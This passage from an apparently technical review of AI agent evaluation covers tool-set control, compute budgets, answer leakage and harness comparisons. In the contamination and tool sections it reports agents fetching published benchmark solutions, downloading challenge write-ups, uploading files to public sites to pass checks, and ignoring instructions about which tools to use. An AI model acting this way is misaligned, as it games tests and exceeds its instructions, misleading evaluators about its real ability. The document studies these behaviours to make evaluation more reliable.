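| Names | Every tool's name and how the tools are grouped | A model may have learned particular names in training |
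| Descriptions | The full text the model sees, with all parameters and any manuals it can open | They affect which tools the model finds and how it uses them |
| Tool search | The search program and the number of results | A better search program helped GPT-4.1 but not GPT-5-mini in TheMCPCompany |
| Versions | The exact release of each tool and server, with its settings | An update can add, remove or break tools |
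| Output limits | The maximum length or number of results, and what happens to the rest | A model can't use information that the harness has cut off |
| Error messages | Their exact wording, and which failures lead to a new run | A good message can tell the model what to do next |
| Network access | Which addresses the model and its programs can reach | Open access adds tools that nobody listed |
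| Starting state | All files, accounts and records at the start of each task | Leftover work can help with later tasks |
| Live services | A snapshot, or the dates of the runs and the raw responses | The correct answer may change between runs |

Tool names probably matter less for strong general models than for small models trained with one set of tools, such as the model Kim and colleagues tested. MultiVerse uses invented names for its services, such as "gridwell_mail" for Gmail. In a pilot with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant change in success after the renaming. Publishing the names takes little effort, though, and lets others test models for which the names do matter.

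Giving an agent documentation can raise or lower its score. When Bechard and colleagues gave the terminal agent the official documentation, Sonnet 4.6's score rose by 4.7 points on ERPNext and fell by 6.3 on ServiceNow. The ERPNext pages explain how to create each kind of record. The ServiceNow pages are mostly for people using the website, or list the whole API without indicating which part to use, and the agent spent much of its time reading them.

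The effect of an output limit depends on the agent's other tools. An agent with a terminal can save a long reply to a file and extract the few lines it needs. An agent that can only send API requests has to read the whole reply in its context, so the same limit may affect it much more. Error messages can help some models more than others. In TheMCPCompany, GPT-5 often inferred from a tool's parameters that it first needed another tool, for example to look up a username, while GPT-4.1 often inferred this only after an error.

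Harnesses often come with their own tools, and these belong on the list even if the evaluator never intended to offer them. When Yang and colleagues first left such tools in place, some models ran database queries in search of real emails and used up their allowance of calls. In the harness Hermes, an agent uploaded an image to a public file-sharing site to solve a task, and the automatic checks counted this as a success. Open access to the web would also have let agents find the published solutions. The researchers removed the extra tools or, where that was impossible, confined them to a separate sandbox. This made the comparison cleaner, but the scores no longer measure what these harnesses can do in normal use.

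Removing a tool is more reliable than telling a model not to use it. In TheMCPCompany's Azure tasks, GPT-4.1 and o3 often used the command line despite clear instructions to use the MCP tools.

When tasks run one after another, it is easy to overlook the state each one starts from. Bechard and colleagues deliberately let Sonnet 4.6 keep notes between tasks, and its score rose by 5.3 points on ERPNext and 3.4 on ServiceNow, where the average cost also fell by 43.7%. A comparison is therefore unfair if one model's notes survive by accident and another's do not. Resetting everything before each task prevents this.

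Live services are the hardest part of the tool set to keep fixed. ToolBench drew on 16,464 live APIs, and when other researchers later tried them, only 44.4% gave a successful response. Some of the failures came from wrong parameters or errors in reading the documentation, not from services that had disappeared, but a new model clearly can't take the same test as an old one. Fixing the version of an MCP server solves only part of the problem if the server still fetches data from a live site, as in MCP-Atlas. A simulation avoids this by starting every run from the same database, and a fixed collection of pages can do the same for web search. If the test requires the live service, the evaluator can run all the models during the same period, alternate between them, and save every response. To add a model months later, the evaluator then needs to rerun the older models alongside it.

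Finally, the evaluator has to keep the grading method fixed along with the tools. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same set-up 23 times on LiveMCPBench, which uses a language model as the judge, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. That 18.9-point spread is larger than most of the tool effects described above.

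## Equalising budgets and keeping answers out of reach

Even with a fixed tool set, a model with tools may have two advantages over a bare model that are unrelated to how well it uses the tools. It usually does more computation on each question. If its tools can reach the internet, it may also find the benchmark's answers there.

### What to hold equal

Evaluators can limit tokens, calls, time or money, and each limit suits some configurations better than others.

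| Equal quantity | What it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Tools that do a lot of work outside the main model | Ignores the cost of running the tools |
| Calls | Harnesses that put a lot of text into each call | One call can cost many times as much as another |
| Time | Small models, fast hardware and tools that run in parallel | Results change with the load on the servers |
| Money | Models with low prices | Prices change, and discounts differ between providers |

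Equal calls need not mean equal cost, because the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If the first prompt has p tokens and each step adds g more, the total input over n steps is

np + g × n(n − 1)/2

With p and g both equal to 1,000, doubling the number of steps from ten to twenty almost quadruples the input, from 55,000 tokens to 210,000.

Harnesses also differ in how many input tokens they send per step. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the model GLM-5.3-Flash on the same software bugs in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose only tool is bash. The model took an average of 88 steps per task in Claude Code and 80 in mini-SWE-agent. But an average step sent about 75,000 input tokens in Claude Code and 46,000 in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Code cost almost twice as much. A limit on calls can also miss some of them. The study allowed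 300 steps per task but counted only those in the main conversation, so any calls by subagents did not count toward the limit.

Measuring usage in money combines these quantities into one number, but that number depends on each provider's prices. Providers often charge less for input they have recently processed. In the study, one provider charged 28.7% of the full price for such input and another charged 3.3%. Evaluators should therefore choose one limit and record the other quantities: new input, repeated input, output, calls, time, and the cost of any models that run inside the tools.

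### Plotting score against cost

If the budgets differ, evaluators can plot each configuration with cost per task on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. One configuration *dominates* another if it scores at least as high, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. Choosing among them depends on how much each additional point of score is worth to the user.

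With GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4, the harness PI beat DeepSeek Harness by 7.9 points at less than a quarter of the cost. Liu and Han cite a more extreme case from Vats and Golev: on a public benchmark of terminal tasks, the same model scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens. The ratio in dollars may be much smaller because of discounts for repeated input.

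A single score per configuration can still mislead, because many models can use more or less computation on a question. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the model gpt-oss-120b with two search programs at three levels of reasoning effort. The better program led by about 14 to 15 points at every level. But the model scored 28.7% with the worse program at high effort, making about 19 searches per question, and only 24.9% with the better program at low effort, making about 2. Comparing only those two runs would favour the worse program, whereas plotting each program's scores across several budgets would show which was better.

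### Giving the bare model the same budget

A model without tools can use a larger budget by answering each question several times, with the evaluator taking the most common answer, or by reasoning for longer. To make it reason for longer, the evaluator raises the effort setting or output limit until the average cost matches that of the run with tools.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes-or-no questions, and each attempt at a question costs 2 cents when the model has no tools. The model is right 80% of the time on 60 of the questions and 30% of the time on the other 40, so its expected score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 60. With tools, it scores 70 but costs 10 cents per question. For the same 10 cents, the model could attempt each question five times without tools.

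A majority vote is right when at least three of the five attempts are right. The chance of this is 94.2% on the easier questions and 16.3% on the harder ones, which gives an expected score of 0.942 × 60 + 0.163 × 40 = 63.

| Configuration | Cost per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model, one attempt | 2 cents | 60 |
| Bare model, majority of five | 10 cents | 63 |
| Model with tools | 10 cents | 70 |
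| Bare model, any of five attempts right | 10 cents | 93 |

With equal budgets, the tools add 7 points, not 10. Voting adds little here because it helps only on questions the model usually gets right, and it makes a correct answer less likely on the harder ones.

In the last row, a question counts as solved if any attempt was right, which is not a fair use of the budget. A user without the answer key couldn't tell which attempt to trust, and a model could pass a yes-or-no question by giving each answer once. This scoring is reasonable only if the model can check its own attempts, for example by running tests that come with a programming task.

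Sometimes the bare model's score stops rising before the model has used as much computation as the run with tools. Extra computation of this kind then can't explain the remaining gap.

Evaluators should set the budget before the runs and tell the model about it. In a study by Liu and Han, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved about 83% of a set of tasks in each of three harnesses. The researchers then counted every attempt with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, and the scores fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in the open-source harness OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. The less the model usually wrote in a harness, the higher it scored there. If it had known about the limit, it might have finished sooner.

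### Does a better harness buy a better score?

Liu and Han's October 2026 study mainly tested whether changing the harness affects a score more than rerunning the same harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, mostly with each harness's usual settings. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. One set had the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators had estimated would take a person more than an hour, and the other had 447 of the remaining tasks. They repeated at least one configuration for every model, and all three for five of the models. The agents had no internet access.

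The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved in each run and how the harnesses' costs compared. The two Qwen models ran on the researchers' own servers and had no list price.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest cost ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | |
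| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 1.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 | 1.1 |

No harness was consistently best. Averaged over the seven models, the largest difference between two harnesses was 1.5 points, which is well within what chance could produce. In a typical pair of runs, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%.

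With only 45 tasks, a statistical test would miss a difference of 13 points about half the time, so the larger set provides better evidence. Across the four models run on the larger set, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. For individual models, the study could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses. The study also shows why a rerun is useful. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run and 3.4 apart in the second. The second difference would have been statistically significant by itself, but the difference over both runs was not.

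The choice of harness did affect some models' scores. Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% of the larger set in OpenCode, compared with 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. This is probably because OpenCode cuts off very long responses and does not ask the model to continue. These cutoffs ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. When the researchers raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the gain could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

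Cost differences also depended on the model. At every step, instructions and tool definitions take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent than in the other two, because it took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code. GLM-5.3-Flash spent 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in score.

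The answer in the paper's full title, "Tokens, Mostly", fits GLM-5.3-Flash but not Claude Opus 5.5, for which the choice of harness made little difference to score or cost. Beyond software bugs, the evidence comes mainly from one model on spreadsheet and data-analysis tasks, where the harnesses again scored about the same. The agents were offline, so the results don't cover any gain a harness might get from its web tools.

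### How models find the answers

In Liu and Han's early runs, some models looked up the answers online. SWE-bench tasks are bugs that developers have already fixed, and the fixes are public on GitHub. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix succeeded, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, but comparing these models while they had internet access would clearly have been unfair to Claude. So the researchers discarded the results and blocked internet access at the network level instead of relying on the prompt.

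*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *search-time contamination* for cases where an agent's search turns up material derived from the benchmark itself. This raises only the score with tools, so it makes the tools look more useful than they are. Ordinary contamination, where a model has seen the answers in training, can raise its score with or without tools.

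One study tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions; and GPQA. It then checked whether the agents had retrieved copies of these benchmarks from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
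| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

In one case, the agent replaced its own answer with the one in the dataset. Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, these copies added only about half a point to the overall HLE score.

But Hugging Face was probably not the only source. When Han and colleagues also restricted searches to pages published before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell. This suggests that later pages had helped, either by discussing the benchmark or by providing ordinary useful information. The date filter was imperfect because some pages don't record when they were published.

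Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face to forums, question banks and exam-preparation sites. They distinguish three kinds of leak:

- The search results point to the benchmark, for example through its name in a web address.
- A page contains the question or its source text, but not the answer.
- A page contains both the question and the answer.

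On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions this way. Two agents with web search can differ widely in how often they reach the answers. On MedQA, another set of medical exam questions, Tongyi found answers to 34 of 1,273 questions, whereas Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100.

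Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from HLE. That estimate is uncertain because they detected explicit answers for only three of those questions, which could add at most about 2 points. The method also assumes that questions with and without signs of a leak are equally hard, which looks doubtful because the agent did better on MedMCQA questions without such signs.

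Models can also find the answers without a search engine. The US standards agency NIST examined attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which the model has to find a hidden string. GPT-5 used online solutions to solve challenges three times, and o3 did so once. In one example, GPT-5 used a command-line program to download a write-up that contained the string. "Holistic Agent Leaderboard" also reports that agents looked up the benchmark.

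### Blocked sites and transcript checks

A blocklist prevents the agent from opening sites known to contain the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes the blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as an appendix, so other evaluators can use or criticise it. A web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, which summarises Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic blocked such sites in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. Anthropic then had another model read all the transcripts, and marked answers wrong where a leak was confirmed.

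Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The blocklist makes it less likely that leaked answers explain the 7.9-point gain, but the run with tools could use up to 3 million tokens. Unless the run without tools had a similar budget, some of the gain may come from extra computation.

Marking leaked answers as wrong is a cautious rule, since the model might have solved some of those questions without help. Blocking the page that contains the answer and running the question again would be fairer.

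Blocklists only cover the copies evaluators know about. Han and colleagues found that people had uploaded copies of HLE and GPQA without the access restrictions on the originals. Some had removed the *canary string*, a unique piece of text that helps developers keep a benchmark out of their training data.

Automatic checks of the transcripts can catch some of what a blocklist misses. *Agent2World* (2025) tested an agent that searches the web and writes programs to simulate an environment. It checked everything the agent had retrieved for any run of ten words that also appeared in the reference solution, and found no matches in 50 tasks. This check works for long solutions that an agent might copy exactly, but it would miss a reworded solution or a leaked answer of one or two words.

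### A fixed collection of documents

BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with 100,195 documents that are the same for every model. Chen and colleagues built it from BrowseComp in three steps:

1. They gave o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every part of the answer.
2. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking these pages and looking for missing evidence. Of the original 1,266 questions, 830 remained.
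3. To add distracting documents, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the researchers collected up to 100 Google results for each.

They then tested models with two search programs. BM25 finds documents that contain the query's words, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a trained model to find documents with a similar meaning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

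| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 when all three searched with BM25, but trailed both by about 7 points with the better search program. Evaluators therefore have to give every model the same search program as well as the same documents, and let it read the same amount of each document. GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% when the search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each result, and 43.6% when Chen and colleagues let it open whole documents.

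The fixed collection also lets evaluators test searching and reasoning separately. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it received all the supporting documents, so most of its failures came from not finding them. With live search, evaluators would not know which documents to supply.

Later studies have used the collection in different ways. *CAFE* (2026) compared stages in the training of a small model, whose exact-match score rose from 4.4% to 7.7%. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), some agents searched the documents with terminal commands and others with a search program. Scores on BrowseComp-Plus are therefore comparable only when the search tools are also the same.

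The collection is tiny compared with the web. To see whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues expanded it to 9.8 million documents, which is almost a hundred times its original size, though they describe it as about ten times. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better search program but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. They tested only two weak models, so the effect on stronger ones is unclear. The collection may also suit the way o3 searches, since o3 found many of the documents.

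### Which protection to use

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Opening known copies of the benchmark | Unknown copies, and routes that the list doesn't cover |
| Fixed collection | Opening anything outside the collection | Whether the agent can cope with the live web |
| Offline run | All online lookups | How well the agent searches |
| Hidden test set | Finding or training on published answers | Whether outsiders can check the questions and marking |

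An offline run is the best choice when the task doesn't require outside information, as with most mathematics and many software bugs. It needs some preparation, because cutting the connection can disable a tool in only one of the systems being compared. OpenCode downloads its file-search program on first use, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without the program, OpenCode's score with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hard tasks was 11 points lower, though a difference of that size on 45 tasks could be due to chance.

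A fixed collection of documents is the fairest way to compare how well models search. A buyer who wants to know how a product performs on the live web has to accept some risk of leaked answers. For such a test, the evaluator can apply a blocklist to every tool, check the transcripts for leaks, and publish the blocklist and the number of leaks found.

Hidden questions can be combined with any of the other three protections, and they are the only one that also keeps answers out of training data. But an agent may reveal a question by sending its text to a search engine, and published transcripts can reveal both questions and answers. Wang and colleagues recommend both private test sets and transparent search records, which are hard to combine. One solution is to show the transcripts to an outside auditor while the questions are in use, and publish them after the questions have been replaced.

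## Testing several models in several harnesses

Models with the same tools and budget can still get different scores because of the harness. Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing such models. A *locked-harness* protocol runs every model in one specified harness. A *factorial design* runs every model in every harness, which gives a grid with one score for each pairing.

The number of attempts is models × harnesses × tasks × runs, so a grid with five harnesses costs about five times as much as a locked harness. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 attempts. Yang and colleagues needed 71,280 attempts for 12 models on MultiVerse. Prices vary widely, but the 21,730 attempts in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000. A grid shows whether the models would rank differently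 in another harness, which a locked harness can't show.

### What a grid measures

If the tools, budget and tasks are the same throughout, evaluators can calculate four quantities from the grid:

- *Harness variance*: how much one model's scores vary across harnesses.
- *Model variance*: how much the scores in one harness vary across models.
- *Interaction*: how far a pairing's score departs from what its model's average and its harness's average would predict.
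- *Ranking reversals*: cases where two models change places when the harness changes.

A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so its unit is squared percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues think that, on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. To test this, they ran GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using each of three versions of one harness. The minimal version keeps the whole history in the prompt and never retries a failed tool call. The improved version summarises old steps, shortens the tool descriptions and retries failed calls. The full version also makes the model check each step, detects loops and can return to an earlier checkpoint. Each score is the average of two runs.

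| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Harness variance | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

GLM-5.1 averages 58.17 across the three harnesses. Its scores are 5.67 and 1.67 points below that average and 7.33 above it. The squares of these differences are 32.11, 2.78 and 53.78, and their mean, 29.56, is the model's harness variance.

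The three models average 53.17 in the minimal harness. GLM-5.1 scores 0.67 below this average, GPT-5.4 1.83 above and Kimi K2.6 1.17 below. The squares of these differences are 0.44, 3.36 and 1.36. Their mean, 1.72, is the model variance for this harness.

The three harness variances average 18.48 and the three model variances average 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. Variances are in squared units, so this ratio makes the harness seem more dominant than it would in ordinary points. The square root of 7.8 is 2.8, so scores typically spread about 2.8 times as far across harnesses as across models.

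A reversal occurs when which model in a pair scores higher changes from one harness to another. With three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses, there are nine comparisons in which to count reversals.

| Lead, in points | Minimal | Improved | Full | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 over GLM-5.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 2 |
| GLM-5.1 over Kimi K2.6 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 5.0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 over Kimi K2.6 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 2 |

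The sign of the lead changes in six of the nine comparisons.

### Which of these results could be chance

Each cell contains 200 attempts, so one attempt is worth half a percentage point. Three of the six reversals involve a half-point lead. If Kimi K2.6 had solved one more task in the minimal harness and one fewer in the improved harness, both half-point leads would have been ties and those three reversals would have disappeared. In the first of the two runs, both were ties and only three comparisons reversed, while all six reversed in the second run.

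The other three involve leads of 2 to 5 points, which are still small on 100 tasks. In Liu and Han's rerun study, changing the model changed the outcome of 26% of tasks. If two equally good models differ on 26 of 100 tasks, and chance decides which of them solves each one, their scores will typically differ by about 4 points. A new sample of tasks could therefore reverse most of these leads again.

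The two runs' scores are also surprisingly close, within one point of each other in all nine cells. Liu and Han found that repeating a run changed 13% of outcomes, which would typically shift a score on 100 tasks by about 3 points. In a similar experiment, scores could easily vary more between runs than they do in this grid.

The grid is good evidence that the harness can change scores a lot, but weak evidence that it changes which of these three models is best. In both runs, every model scored higher with the improved harness than with the minimal one, and higher again with the full one. GLM-5.1 gained 13.0 points in total, and the other two gained 8.5 each.

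### Separating the interaction

The ratio of 7.8 has another limitation, which Wang and colleagues explain with a short proof. The average harness variance combines two things: how much the harnesses differ on average, and the interaction. The average model variance combines the differences between the models' averages with the same interaction. For the grid above, this gives:

- harness variance: 16.67 from the harness averages + 1.81 from the interaction = 18.48
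- model variance: 0.56 from the model averages + 1.81 from the interaction = 2.37

About three quarters of the "model variance" is therefore interaction. The interaction appears in both averages, so the ratio is above 1 whenever the harness averages vary more than the model averages, whatever the size of the interaction.

But the order of the models changes between harnesses only if model and harness interact. If a better harness adds ten points to every model, harness variance is high but the order stays the same. For comparing models, a more useful number is the interaction variance divided by the variance of the model averages. In this grid it is 1.81 ÷ 0.56, or about 3.2, so the models' relative scores depend more on which harness each model is paired with than on any general difference between the models.

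Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard for a smaller and cheaper version of SWE-bench Verified, gives an example of a large harness effect without an interaction. Zhang and colleagues cite its results for SWE-Agent, a harness made for editing code, and HAL Generalist, a general-purpose harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL Generalist, while GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in HAL Generalist, so an evaluator who used only one of the harnesses would have found the same 22-point lead for Claude with either. A third model, o4-mini, dropped by nearly 48 points, so the interaction is not zero for every pair of models.

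### Studies that find a smaller harness effect

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reach the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues. They tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, at a cost of more than $300,000. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they found a gap of 45.1 points between the best and worst models, 5.2 times the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst harnesses.

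The eight models differed greatly in ability, from Claude Opus 4.6 down to GPT-5-nano, so a wide range of results was almost guaranteed. Each model ran only in Terminus-2, a harness that works with any developer's models, and in its own developer's harness, so there are no results for Claude in Codex or GPT in Claude Code. The analysis estimates a single effect for each harness across all models, so it doesn't show how much a harness's effect depends on the model.

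*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested each of three models in each of three harnesses on 642 repaired software tasks. Two of the harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, but the third, mini-swe-agent, does not.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
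| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

They report that the model explained 2.7% of the variance, the harness 0.3%, and the task 32%. Most of the rest was not explained by any of the three. The shares for model and harness look negligible because they are shares of the variation in single pass-or-fail outcomes, most of which comes from task difficulty and luck. The model's 2.7% corresponds to an 8.5-point gap between the average scores of Kimi K3 and Inkling, which would matter to most users.

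Zhang and colleagues calculated variances from average scores, so their numbers must be converted before they can be compared with these percentages. With an overall success rate of 58.1%, the variance of a single outcome is 0.581 × 0.419 = 0.2434, or 2,434 squared percentage points. The harness component is 16.67, so the harness explains about 0.7% of the variation between single attempts, even in the grid where it seemed to dominate.

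The grid from Dan and colleagues also leaves little room for harness effects, because two of its models solve more than 95% of the tasks in every harness. Inkling, which has more room to improve, scored 7.5 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi. A task-by-task comparison confirms that Pi was worse for Inkling, which solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi. The choice of harness affected Kimi K3's token use more than its score. It used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi.

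In MultiVerse, Yang and colleagues compared four harnesses made for end users with a bare harness, a simple loop with no extra features. Over all 12 models and four kinds of task, the end-user harnesses scored almost the same as the bare one, 0.05 points lower on average.

That average includes large effects in opposite directions. On tasks where the agent has to ask the user for missing information, switching from the bare harness to OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7. Both changes appeared in all three runs. Chance alone would typically move such a score by about 2 points, judging by how often outcomes changed when Yang and colleagues repeated a run. But these are two of 192 possible comparisons, so their size is probably exaggerated.

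The transcripts show how a harness can affect the same model's behaviour. In one of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the user for the missing detail in the bare harness, but in OpenClaw it made more than 150 tool calls searching for information that only the user had.

These effects rarely changed the overall ranking. Yang and colleagues checked whether each of the 66 possible pairs of the 12 models kept its bare-harness order in the four other harnesses. The order stayed the same in 251 of 264 cases, and no model moved more than two places overall. Within a single kind of task, models moved up to four places.

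### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how similar the models are. Zhang and colleagues chose three models for their nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which kept the model variance low from the start. They acknowledge that the ratio of 7.8 isn't universal.

Other grids show how much the ratio depends on this choice. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. The next table applies the same formulas to its published scores, the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* grid, and two of the four task types in *MedicalHarness*. The interaction ratio is the interaction divided by the variance of the model averages.

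| Grid | Harness variance ÷ model variance | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Yao and colleagues, the eight strongest models | 0.96 | 1.3 |
| Yao and colleagues, all ten models | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues, finding facts in long patient histories | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Wang and colleagues, clinical calculations | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Dan and colleagues, three models | 0.22 | 0.14 |

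Adding the two weakest models to the Harness-Bench grid lowers the first ratio from 0.96 to 0.55, although those models' scores are the most sensitive to the harness. For the patient histories, Wang and colleagues report a ratio of 0.64 with all five of their models and 1.45 with three of them. With the same harnesses and tasks, a study can therefore find that the harness matters more or that the model does, depending on which models it includes.

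Stronger models also tend to vary less across harnesses. In Harness-Bench, the correlation between a model's average score and the spread of its scores across harnesses was −0.76. Nine models had gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between their best and worst harnesses. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, had a gap of 39.2 points, scoring 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest average, the share of tasks that earned full credit varied by 9.1 points across harnesses.

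The choice of harnesses matters in the same way. The minimal harness in the grid by Zhang and colleagues lacks the retries, summaries and checks that the full version has, so a large difference between them is unsurprising. Dan and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues mostly used finished products, whose developers have already fixed the most damaging weaknesses. HAL Generalist is also a finished harness, but it was compared on software tasks with a harness built for them.

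Some large gaps come from faulty connections between a harness and the model or benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* warns that harnesses can fail silently and make a model look weaker than it is. It also reports that the researchers had to discard the results of one customer-service harness because it had leaked benchmark data, which they discovered only after paying for the runs. Wang and colleagues had to change the default settings of three of their five harnesses. OpenClaw's output limit had cut off tool calls on 15 of the 32 calculation tasks, ZeroClaw stopped showing the model its tools after about 11 steps, and Codex needed automatic approval of tool calls on the browser tasks. Dan and colleagues found that Pi and OpenCode would not install on some of the benchmark's machines. After they fixed this, a mismatch between two copies of the program Node still caused 13 failures.

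As with impossible tasks, a buyer should see these failures, but in a comparison of models they are errors in the experiment.

The answers themselves can help identify this kind of problem. Wang and colleagues measured how often each pairing gave any answer on two kinds of task, then compared scores on only the questions that a model had answered in all five harnesses. Scores on these questions usually differed by 2 to 6 points between harnesses, while the share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. Most of the harness effect on these tasks came from whether the model gave an answer before it stopped or ran out of time, and much less came from the quality of the answers.

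Finally, noise can look like an interaction between model and harness. Harness-Bench and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* counted one attempt per task for each model-harness pairing, so their interaction ratios partly reflect chance. Noise also adds roughly the same amount to harness variance and model variance, which pulls the ratio between them towards 1. In MultiVerse, outcomes differed in 24.7% of comparisons between the bare harness and another one, and in 21.7% of comparisons between repeated runs of the same pairing. Solving a task in only one harness is therefore weak evidence that the harness helped.

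Repeated runs make it possible to separate the interaction between model and harness from differences between runs. In *MedicalHarness*, the model accounted for an average of 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between runs for 18%. On one kind of task, where success was rare, differences between runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model.

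Testing on new tasks is another way to check whether an interaction between model and harness is real. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then compared those choices, on other tasks, with the best single harness for all the models. Choosing a harness for each model raised the share of tasks with full credit by about 2.6 points but changed the average score by less than 0.2 points. Most of the apparent advantage of matching harnesses to models therefore disappeared from the average score on the new tasks, though not from the share of tasks with full credit.

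### More tasks or more harnesses

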